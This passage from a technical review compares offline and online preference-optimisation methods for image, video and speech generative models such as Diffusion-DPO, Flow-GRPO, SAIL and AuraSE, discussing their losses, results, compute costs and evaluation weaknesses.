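Long lists also added little. In a smaller test on 100 prompts, lists of up to 30 images gave a PickScore of 21.95 and lists of two gave 21.89. Most of the advantage over Diffusion-DPO therefore seems to come from the PickScore labels and the different loss and training settings. PickScore was trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic, so LAIR in effect replaces each person's choice with an average over many people. This should remove some random disagreement, but it also passes on any errors in PickScore, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

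### Single labels and real winners

Diffusion-KTO (2024) trains on individual images, each labelled good or bad, instead of pairs. It maximises a utility that is an S-shaped function of an image's implicit reward relative to a baseline. The utility rises with the implicit reward for good images and falls for bad ones. These labels are easier to collect than comparisons because a user can approve or reject one image at a time.

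Diffusion-KTO learns from unpaired labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPD prompts, it outscored Diffusion-DPO on all five measures, with an ImageReward of 0.68 against 0.31. But unpaired good and bad images can differ in subject as well as quality. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* that if cats happen to be common among the bad images, the model may learn to avoid cats. Pairs reduce this problem because both images answer the same prompt, so their subjects are mostly the same.

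Winners can also be real data instead of generated samples. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with videos of people in motion, where every sample from the starting model may have tangled limbs. Choosing the least bad sample as the winner gives the model no example of correct movement, and annotators find the choice difficult.

RealDPO uses real videos as winners. The team collected footage of everyday activities such as sports, eating and walking, filtered it with a video-understanding model and by hand, and generated a caption for each clip. Before training, the generator, CogVideoX-5B, made three losing videos from each caption, so training requires no sampling. The loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss, with errors measured on the predicted clean video. The reference model slowly follows the trained model, with each update combining 99.6% of its old weights with 0.4% of the trained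 model's.

Cheng and colleagues asked people to rank videos from five models and converted the ranks into scores. RealDPO scored 73.3 for overall quality, the untuned model 65.6 and SFT on the real videos 58.2. For motion quality, the scores were 71.0, 65.6 and 59.1. Cheng and colleagues call the scores win rates, but all five models scored above 50, which would be impossible if the scores were simply the share of matches each model won against the others.

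The comparison with SFT supports the use of losers, since imitating the real videos alone gave worse results than leaving the model untuned. Automatic scores differed less. When a vision-language model judged motion quality on the team's own test set, RealDPO scored 91.7%, the untuned model 90.2% and two methods based on reward models 92.0%.

A model can learn more from preference pairs when the winners are real videos, but real videos differ from generated losers in more than movement. Camera noise, lighting and video compression could all separate the two groups. The model can widen its margin by learning any of these differences, whether or not they matter to viewers.

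### Where stored pairs suit the task

A fixed dataset is less limiting when the desired behaviour is known in advance and the starting model can already produce it. Personalised safety meets both conditions. An image model can generate both a violent scene and a harmless version of it, and training has to teach it which one to give each user.

Lei and colleagues created preference pairs whose labels depend on the user's profile. They froze the generator and trained extra attention layers that read a numerical description of the user. These layers make generation about 6% slower, and each user's description takes up 16 kilobytes.

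In the main test, a classifier estimated what share of SDXL's images from the dataset's prompts were inappropriate. The share was 58% for the untuned model and 47% for SafetyDPO, an earlier method that applies one standard to everyone. For Lei and colleagues' model, it ranged from 39% under the most permissive profile to 10% under the strictest. Image quality fell somewhat, from an average aesthetic score of 5.90 for the untuned model to 5.51 under the strictest profile. Some of the suppression seems to apply to all users, because the share fell by a third even for a user who permits most content.

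A language model judged whether each image stayed within the user's limits. It passed 68.4% of the images, compared with 57.2% of those SafetyDPO produced from prompts that another language model had rewritten for the user. For users not in the training data, the pass rate was still 65.2%.

The training generalised less well to new concepts than to new users. For harmful concepts outside the dataset, 35.2% of the tuned model's images were inappropriate, compared with 12.4% for concepts in the dataset. The untuned model's rate on the new concepts was 85.5%, so the training did generalise to them. Still, adding examples of a missing concept would probably work better than further training on the same pairs. An online method would have the same problem unless its prompts and reward covered the missing concept.

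### When the pairs grow old

Even pairs from the model's own samples lose value as training proceeds. A team tuning a large text-to-video generator reported this in 2025. The generator made several videos for each prompt, human annotators rated them, and the team trained the generator with DPO on the resulting pairs. Visual quality improved at first, but stopped improving once the model could easily distinguish winners from losers.

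The team attributed this to the videos having come from earlier versions of the generator. After several rounds of DPO, faults such as distorted bodies had become rare, so the model had little left to learn from pairs that contrasted a distorted video with an undistorted one. The DPO gradient also fades on pairs the model already orders well, which would contribute. Updating the reference model would restore the gradient, but the model would then relearn distinctions it had already learned.

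To remedy this, the team trained a reward model on the annotators' judgements and used it to score new videos during training. They would periodically collect fresh human ratings and update the reward model so that it could judge the generator's current faults. The ratings then train a model that can score any number of new videos, instead of forming pairs that become outdated. This brings back the reward model that DPO had removed, along with the risk that the generator exploits the reward model's errors. The team did not report how much the change improved results.

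### A model that labels its own samples

SAIL generates new pairs without a separate reward model. He and colleagues start with 50,000 human pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic v2, and train on them with Diffusion-DPO. They then repeat the following steps, with new prompts in each round:

1. Generate eight images for each prompt with the current model.
2. Compute each image's implicit reward from the current model and the original one, averaged over ten random draws of timestep and noise.
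3. Take the image with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the human pairs and train with DPO, using the current model as the new reference.

After three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAIL scored close to or above Diffusion-DPO trained on all the human pairs, as measured on Pick-a-Pic prompts. Its ImageReward was 0.23 against 0.21 and its HPSv2 score was 26.75 against 26.57, but its PickScore was slightly lower, at 21.00 against 21.07. When SAIL started from the full dataset instead, two rounds raised ImageReward from 0.21 to 0.43.

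These results are surprising, because Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of a released Diffusion-DPO model ordered human pairs no better than chance. SAIL's version should be less noisy, since it averages ten draws and compares only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight images. But the gain may also come from updating the reference model in each round, which accounted for most of the improvement in Kang and colleagues' method. Testing several rounds on human pairs alone would separate the two explanations, but He and colleagues did not do this.

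They did find that the choice of labels matters. When they replaced the implicit reward with an aesthetic scorer in the first round, the aesthetic score was higher (5.53 instead of 5.46), but ImageReward was lower (0.09 instead of 0.11).

The self-made labels contain no new human judgements. They can extend what the model learned from the 50,000 pairs to new images, but they can also reinforce its mistakes. When He and colleagues left out the human pairs in the second round, PickScore fell slightly below its first-round value, images from different starting noises began to look alike, and the implicit reward became less accurate. The stored pairs were therefore still a useful check on the model, even though their images were outdated.

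### Stored winners against fresh losers

Diffusion-DRO uses stored images only as examples of what to produce. Wu and colleagues, who developed the method, argue that in ordinary preference pairs, a choice between two good images gives little information, and two bad images contain nothing worth copying. They therefore scored the images in Pick-a-Pic with HPSv2 and kept the best 500 as demonstrations. A recent copy of the model being trained generates the losing images.

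For a demonstration noised to x_t with noise ε, and a state y_t that the recent copy reaches while generating an image, the core of the loss is

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε_copy(y_t, t, c) − ε_θ(y_t, t, c)‖²

The first term is ordinary SFT on the demonstration. The second rewards the trained model for predicting something different from the copy on the copy's own samples. Immediately after the copy is updated, the two networks are identical and the second term has no gradient, so training begins as SFT. Once the demonstrations have moved the trained model away from the copy, the second term pushes it further. A threshold stops training on an example when its margin is wide enough, so this push does not continue indefinitely.

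The table gives Diffusion-DRO's win rates on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, in per cent. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the same demonstrations | 71.2 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 78.4 | 83.2 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
| Diffusion-DPO, started from the SFT model | 64.0 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

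Training with fresh losers improved on SFT by every measure, so the gain doesn't come only from good demonstrations. In a user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO to the untuned model 75% of the time, and to Diffusion-DPO started from the SFT model 57% of the time. The released Diffusion-DPO model, trained on about 850,000 pairs, did much worse than Diffusion-DRO on three of the four measures but better on CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts.

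The result suggests that a few hundred well-chosen images can improve a weak model more than a large set of mixed pairs can. It is weaker evidence about stronger models, for which the best images in Pick-a-Pic may not be good demonstrations. The method also assumes that the demonstrations are better than the model's current samples. If the model's samples became better than the demonstrations, the loss would push the model away from them.

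### Best and worst of a fresh group

VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO*, the 2026 documentation of a training library for generative models, describes a default recipe that builds each preference pair from the current model's images. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, a reward model or a program scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring images become the winner and loser. The trainer noises both to the same timestep with the same noise and applies the Flow-DPO loss with a constant β and a frozen reference model. The library can apply the same loss to stored pairs, so switching from offline to online training changes only the source of the images.

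In the example configuration, the image model Qwen-Image learns to render text. It generates 16 images per prompt in 35 steps each, and a vision-language model reads the text in them. A pair therefore requires at least 560 denoiser evaluations before training on it, compared with none for a stored pair. PNAPO also trains on a model's own images, but it generates them once, before training.

Pairing the best and worst images in a group gives clearer pairs than random sampling. At the 24% success rate in the earlier object-positioning example, two random images would include one correct and one incorrect 36% of the time, while a group of 16 would include both kinds 99% of the time. This solves part of the coverage problem, because the winner is a successful image that the current model can produce.

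The recipe keeps the pairs current but still discards the size of the score gap, so the loss treats a perfect image paired with a failure the same way as two images with nearly equal scores. It also allows ties, because the trainer checks only that the winner's score is not lower than the loser's. If all 16 images render the text perfectly, the pair is arbitrary, but the loss still pushes the model away from a correct image. Such groups become more common as the model improves. Skipping ties or weighting each pair by its score difference would avoid this, and the scores are already available.

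## Offline and online training compared on the same tasks

Flow-GRPO differs from Diffusion-DPO in two independent ways. It trains on fresh samples instead of stored pairs, and it uses the probabilities of steps in real sampling chains instead of denoising errors on forward-noised images.

| | Denoising errors | Sampled chains |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Diffusion-DPO, PNAPO | OP-GRPO, in part (it reuses chains from earlier versions of the model) |
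| Fresh data | Online Flow-DPO, DiffusionNFT | Flow-GRPO, D3PO |

The methods also use their labels differently. DPO compares two images at a time, while Flow-GRPO gives every image in a group its own advantage. A higher score for Flow-GRPO could come from any of these differences, so the most useful experiments change only one of them.

### Refreshing the data while keeping the loss

An appendix to the Flow-GRPO paper comes closest to isolating the age of the data. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four methods. At every step, each method generated a group of images of the same size (24 in the main experiments) and scored them with the same reward. Only the update differed:

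- SFT trains on the image with the highest reward.
- Reward-weighted regression trains on all the images, with weights from a softmax over their rewards.
- Flow-DPO takes the image with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser.
- Flow-GRPO trains on all the images according to their advantages.

The comparison covered offline and online versions of SFT, reward-weighted regression and Flow-DPO on two tasks, one with PickScore as the reward and the other with GenEval. The offline versions used the pretrained model to generate images throughout, while the online versions replaced the sampling model with the current model every 40 steps.

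Flow-GRPO beat every other method by a wide margin, and online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. SFT and DPO improved as training went on, but reward-weighted regression, which imitates even the poor images a little, did not. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of SkyReels-V2, a video generator, also found online DPO better than offline DPO.

The offline version in this test is much stronger than training on Pick-a-Pic because it never runs out of new images, a consistent reward labels them, and the winner is the best of a whole group. Even for object positions, almost every group would contain a correct image, so offline DPO had examples of success. It still did worse than online training because it lacked examples of the mistakes that the model still made after some training. Training on other models' images, with one human choice per pair, should be at a greater disadvantage.

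DPO was still unstable when trained on fresh data. When the team searched for the best β for online DPO, they found that a smaller value did not always help and that a very small one made training collapse.

The gap between online DPO and Flow-GRPO is harder to explain because the methods differ in several ways. Flow-GRPO uses sampled chains and learns from 24 images, where DPO learns from two. Its samples also come from a more recent version of the model, while those for online DPO can be up to 40 steps old.

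### Denoising errors against sampled chains

Choi and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They drew fresh samples in every run and varied the loss, the estimate of an image's probability, and the sampler.

They tested GRPO and three simpler losses. The simplest, exact policy gradient (EPG), subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward to get an advantage A, then maximises

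ρ A log p_θ(x|c) − β KL

Here ρ is the image's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the version of the model that generated it, and ρ is held constant when computing the gradient. EPG drops GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

The proximal version, PEPG, adds a penalty for moving away from the version that generated the images, p_old. If each round of training reached its exact optimum, the new model would be

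p_new ∝ [ p_ref exp( r/β ) ]^( η/(1 + η) ) × p_old^( 1/(1 + η) )

where η sets the size of the step. Each round thus moves the model part of the way from its current state to the optimum of the reward objective. The last loss, proximal advantage regression (PAR), penalises the squared difference between a scaled advantage and log( p_θ/p_old ). It fits the change in an image's log-probability to the image's score, much as DPO fits a difference between two implicit rewards to a choice.

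EPG, PEPG and PAR all have the same optimum, p_ref exp(r/β) rescaled to sum to one, which is also the target of DPO. In theory, the choice among them affects only how training reaches that optimum.

The probability estimate came either from the steps of the sampling chain or from velocity errors on the finished image. The chain estimate requires a random sampler, while the velocity estimate works with any sampler. The table gives results for models trained on the GenEval reward.

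| Loss | Probability estimate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Chain | Random | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Chain | Random, with CFG | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| EPG | Denoising error | Random | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| EPG | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | Denoising error | Random | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
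| PAR | Denoising error | Random | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
| PAR | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | Denoising error | Deterministic | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the probability estimate matters most and the loss matters little, but the final GenEval scores only partly support this. Only one pair of runs differs in the estimate alone. Both runs use EPG with a random sampler and no CFG, and the chain estimate scored slightly higher than the estimate based on denoising errors (0.92 against 0.90). The run with denoising errors was also the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable.

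The stronger evidence is speed. PEPG with denoising errors and a deterministic sampler reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in an average of 90 GPU-hours over three runs (standard deviation 4.5). PAR took 102 hours, DiffusionNFT took about twice as long as PEPG, and Flow-GRPO took 423 hours. EPG with sampled chains took about 750 hours and averaged only 0.93.

Most of the speed advantage over Flow-GRPO came from the sampler. With denoising errors and a random sampler, training was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, and switching to a deterministic sampler raised this to about 4.6 times. The random sampler needed 40 steps to produce stable images, compared with 10 for the deterministic one. The training loop noises each finished image to the timesteps the sampler visited, so fewer steps reduce the computation for both training and sampling.

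Training on denoising errors still accounts for part of the improvement, because it makes the deterministic sampler usable. Flow-GRPO can train on blurry 10-step images because its loss uses only their ranking and the sampling steps that produced them. A loss that adds noise to the finished images would train the model to reproduce the blur in the higher-ranked ones.

The finding that the loss matters little applies mainly to the runs that used denoising errors. Among the methods that use chains, Flow-GRPO was much faster than EPG, though the two may also have differed in their use of CFG. Methods that use denoising errors on fresh images can still do worse than Flow-GRPO. When Choi and colleagues ran an earlier one, advantage-weighted matching (AWM), it scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text rendering, below Flow-GRPO's 0.95 and 0.92. AWM's GenEval run made 200 gradient updates, compared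 with 720 for PEPG, so shorter training may explain part of the gap.

The paper measures the gain from 0.24, the untuned model's score without CFG. But according to the appendix, the team tested every method on GenEval with CFG, so the fairer baseline is the untuned model's score with CFG, 0.63. Small differences on the measures not used in training mean little, since PAR's HPSv2.1 score was 0.300 in the main experiment but averaged 0.263 over three further runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

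### The estimate that worked was not the likelihood bound

The denoising errors need a weight for each timestep, and Choi and colleagues compared three. The first, (1 − t)/t, makes the sum of velocity errors a true ELBO. The second is constant. The third, an adaptive weight they used in most runs, multiplies the squared error by t and divides it by the size of the error. This gives more weight to high-noise timesteps and keeps large errors from dominating.

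The constant and adaptive weights both gave stable training and high scores, but the ELBO weight did not. This is hard to explain if success depends on estimating likelihood well, since the ELBO weight has the strongest justification as a likelihood estimate. The result agrees better with the Flow-DPO experiments, in which a constant weight beat one that vanishes at high noise. In both cases, training at high noise seems to matter more than a faithful likelihood bound.

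Averaging the error over all timesteps before computing the loss was no better than using one timestep at a time, which Diffusion-DPO also does. This is some evidence that the practice is harmless, though it is weaker for DPO itself, because the log-sigmoid penalises a noisy margin in a way that these losses do not. Flow-GRPO makes a similar simplification. The probability ratio of a whole chain is the product of the ratios of its steps, but Flow-GRPO clips and adds up the separate ratios instead.

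### What this implies about offline DPO

Diffusion-DPO and the fastest of these online methods both use a change in denoising error in place of a change in log-likelihood. Online training succeeded with this substitution, which suggests that the weakness of offline DPO comes more from its data or its pairwise loss than from its use of denoising errors.

But every run used fresh samples, so the study cannot show that denoising errors work equally well on stored ones. The error in the substitution can grow as the two models being compared move apart. They stay close in the online runs because, after each epoch, the model that generates the samples moves at least halfway to the trained model. Diffusion-DPO usually compares the trained model with the starting model, however far training has gone. The same estimate could therefore be accurate enough online and misleading offline.

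A direct test would use the starting model to generate and score a large set of images, keep the chains, and train on this fixed set with each kind of estimate. If training went badly with both estimates, the likely cause would be the age of the data. If it went badly only with the denoising errors, the likely cause would be the substitution.

### DPO on fresh samples and real chains

An experiment on discrete flow models suggests that the pairwise loss is part of the problem. These models generate an image by randomly changing tokens instead of removing Gaussian noise. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability of each sampling step in such a model and uses it in a version of GRPO. For comparison, it also uses these probabilities in an online DPO loss called dFlowDPO.

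For each prompt, dFlowDPO takes the chain with the highest reward as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. It applies a logistic loss to each step, as D3PO does, and measures the change in probability against the version of the model that produced the chains. Both methods trained the same model, FUDOKI, with PickScore as the reward, the same number of sampling steps and no penalty for diverging from the original model.

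PickScore rose faster under dFlowDPO than under dFlowGRPO at first, but fell steadily after 700 training steps. Under dFlowGRPO, it kept rising, from 20.87 to 23.00. The usual explanations for DPO's failures, stale pairs and poor probability estimates, do not apply here.

The result may have other causes. GRPO clips the change in each step's probability, whereas nothing in dFlowDPO stops the loser's probability from continuing to fall. The team took β from the Flow-GRPO paper, and another value might have prevented the decline. Still, the DPO baseline in *DanceGRPO* also trained on fresh samples and barely improved on the untuned model.

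This is consistent with the finding that the choice of loss matters little, because Choi and colleagues tested no pairwise losses. Every loss they tested uses a numerical score for each image in a group, so a group of 24 images provides 24 scores, whereas DPO uses only which image was best and which was worst. This may be why online Flow-DPO fell short of Flow-GRPO, whether or not the use of chains also helped.

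### Speech enhancement: an offline method that competes

Most comparisons use images. Speech enhancement, which recovers clear speech from a noisy recording, is a different test because a generative model's output can sound clear and natural but contain the wrong words.

In *AuraSE*, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained one flow model for this task with several methods. The reward combined an automatic quality score (40%) with word accuracy, similarity to the speaker's voice and similarity of meaning (20% each). The baselines were GRPO with a random sampler and offline DPO, which used a frozen reference model and pairs generated once.

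The paper's own method, Inference Policy Optimization (IPO), keeps the DPO loss with velocity errors but changes how the model generates candidates. It processes each recording with eight sampler settings, which differ in guidance strength, the scale of the starting noise and the number of steps. Even the most successful setting gave the best output only 18.3% of the time. IPO draws a pair from the eight outputs, favouring pairs with a large difference in reward. After some updates, the current model becomes the new reference model and generates new pairs.

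To separate the effect of varied candidates from that of online training, the team also ran online DPO with ordinary candidates and an offline version of IPO. The varied candidates helped on every measure both offline and online. Full IPO was the best of the trained models on every measure. It cut the word error rate from 8.81% to 7.59% and raised the quality score from 3.204 to 3.373.

Offline DPO and GRPO both raised the quality score and the word error rate above those of the starting model. If the results group the offline and online runs separately, which is the most natural reading, offline DPO had an error rate of 9.4%, while online DPO and GRPO had rates of about 11%. The online methods had higher quality scores, at about 3.3 against 3.25. Fresh samples seem to have helped raise the most heavily weighted part of the reward while making the words less accurate. On the same reading,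 offline IPO had an error rate of 8.0% and a quality score of 3.28, so better candidates helped accuracy more than fresh ones did.

Online IPO updates both its training pairs and its reference model, so either change could explain its gain over offline IPO. In image experiments by Kang and colleagues that kept the pairs fixed, updating the reference model was the largest source of improvement.

A very good winner can be harmful. In a further run, the winner was the real clean recording and the loser was the model's ordinary output. The word error rate rose to 13.35%, and the quality score fell below its starting value. The model may have learned differences between real and generated recordings that are unrelated to the words. RealDPO got better videos from real winners, so the effect depends on the task.

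### How fresh the data need to be

Online training always uses slightly old samples. *Flow-DPPO* explains that each training iteration generates a batch of samples, splits it into smaller batches and updates the model on each. After the first update, the model already differs from the one that generated the samples.

Reusing some pairs can be better than reusing none. Shen and colleagues kept their pairs in a buffer and varied how long they reused them. A buffer of intermediate size gave the highest reward and the smoothest training, while a very large one kept stale pairs and ended with a lower reward. Even without a buffer, IPO scored above online DPO and GRPO, so the candidates mattered more than the exact refresh schedule.

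How long samples stay useful also depends on the loss. Flow-GRPO limits each update by clipping the probability ratio ρ of a sampled step. Let d be the distance between the old and new models' average next states, and σ the standard deviation of the step's random noise. The KL divergence between the two step distributions is then d²/(2σ²), while log ρ is a random quantity with

mean −d²/(2σ²) and standard deviation d/σ

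For a KL divergence of 0.02, the log of a single step's ratio has a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratio is therefore mostly noise, and clipping it stops some harmless updates while allowing some large ones. Flow-DPPO instead limits the exact KL divergence, blocking an update only if the divergence is already too large and the update would increase it. The paper reports stable training over several passes through the same samples, where clipping the ratio made results worse. Some of the difficulty of learning from older samples may therefore come from how a method limits its updates.

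### Denoiser calls

An offline update needs no sampling, but how much work this saves depends on what is counted. The table compares the work for a single prompt, using the settings published for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The comparison rests on three assumptions: Flow-GRPO uses CFG in every call, which doubles its count; it trains on all 10 sampling steps; and Flow-DPO samples in the same way as Flow-GRPO but trains on one timestep per pair. In the last column, a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

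| Method | Sampling calls | Training calls | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, one stored pair | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Flow-DPO, best and worst of 24 new images | 480 | 4 | 488 |
| Flow-GRPO, 24 images | 480 | 960 | 2,400 |
| PEPG with denoising errors, 24 images | 240 | 720 | 1,440 |

For each noised image, PEPG calls the model being trained, the version that generated the image and the reference model once each. Flow-GRPO calls only the model being trained and the reference model at this stage, because it can store the old probabilities while sampling.

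Nearly all of Flow-DPO's computation goes into sampling, and it trains on only 2 of the 24 images it generates. Flow-GRPO uses about five times as much computation per prompt, but it trains on every image it generates. Liu and colleagues gave each method the same number of new images in their test, so the amount of computation differed.

PEPG, an online method, takes 180 times as many forward passes per prompt as training on a stored pair, but the totals for a whole run are similar. The standard Diffusion-DPO run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used about two million pairs, or 16 million forward passes. The PEPG run used 360 epochs of 48 prompts, or about 25 million forward passes, so the model trained on far fewer prompts but learned much more from each.

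The online method was even faster in measured training time. Lu and colleagues needed about 250 GPU-hours to train Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with Diffusion-DPO, which raised its GenEval score by 0.01. The online method, PEPG, took 90 hours to reach 0.95 on the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The scores are not directly comparable, because the runs used different hardware and settings and only PEPG trained on the GenEval reward. But the times show that training on stored pairs does not always take less time. PNAPO is a better example of offline training saving time. After generating its images once, it took 21 GPU-hours and raised GenEval by 0.05.

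These counts exclude labelling. An online run must score every new image, which is fast with an object detector and slower with a large vision-language model. For speech, Shen and colleagues had to convert each output to sound and run several metrics on it, which they say makes online training resource-intensive. When only people can judge the outputs, training on stored pairs may be the only affordable option.

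### Using both in sequence

Developers can combine offline and online training. For the image generator Qwen-Image, released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team used DPO for preference training on a relatively large scale, then GRPO for a smaller refinement stage. The team said it did this because offline preference learning is easier to scale.

Training offline first and online second suits the strengths of the two methods. Stored pairs can cover many prompts and kinds of preference, including those that no automatic reward measures well. The online stage can then focus on the remaining errors in a few skills that a program can check, such as rendering text. It can also undo earlier gains that its reward doesn't measure, so the KL term or a mixture of rewards matters more in a second stage than in a first.

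### What the comparisons hold equal

None of the studies equalises everything. The table lists what each one controls.

| Study | Age of the data | Reward and starting model | Compute | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Varied, with the loss fixed | Same | Same number of new images | The training reward |
| Choi and colleagues | Always fresh | Same in the main experiment | GPU-hours reported | The training reward, plus other reward models |
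| Shen and colleagues | Varied, with the loss fixed | Same | GPU-hours compared for online methods | Metrics that form the reward |
| Wan and colleagues | Always fresh | Same | Same number of sampling steps | The training reward |

The most common weakness in these comparisons is that they score models on the same reward used in training. A method that optimises a reward more strongly will usually score higher on it, and online methods can optimise for longer because they keep generating new images to score. High GenEval scores after GenEval training show that the optimisation worked, but not that the model is better in general, even when the test prompts are new.

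Comparisons with published models can also involve models trained on different rewards. For text rendering, Choi and colleagues trained a model on text accuracy, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2.1, and compared it with a Flow-GRPO model trained on text accuracy alone. Their model scored higher on ImageReward (1.34 against 0.95), but the extra rewards could account for the difference.

Results are more mixed on tests outside the reward. On T2I-CompBench++, whose prompts use different objects and relationships from GenEval's, Flow-GRPO raised scores for spatial relations in the image plane from 0.285 to 0.545 and for numbers of objects from 0.593 to 0.675. Texture fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. The gains therefore carried over to different prompts, but mainly in the skills that the reward had measured. When Wan and colleagues trained FUDOKI on GenEval, its GenEval score rose from 0.61 to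 0.93, while its score on DPG-Bench, another test of how well images match their prompts, stayed at about 78.

Human evaluations are rarer still. Shen and colleagues asked 15 experienced listeners to rate enhanced recordings without knowing which system had made them. The model trained with IPO scored 3.74 out of 5 and the model before preference training scored 3.60, each with a margin of error of 0.13. The listeners did not hear the versions trained with DPO or GRPO, so the results support the finished system but don't show how offline and online training compare.
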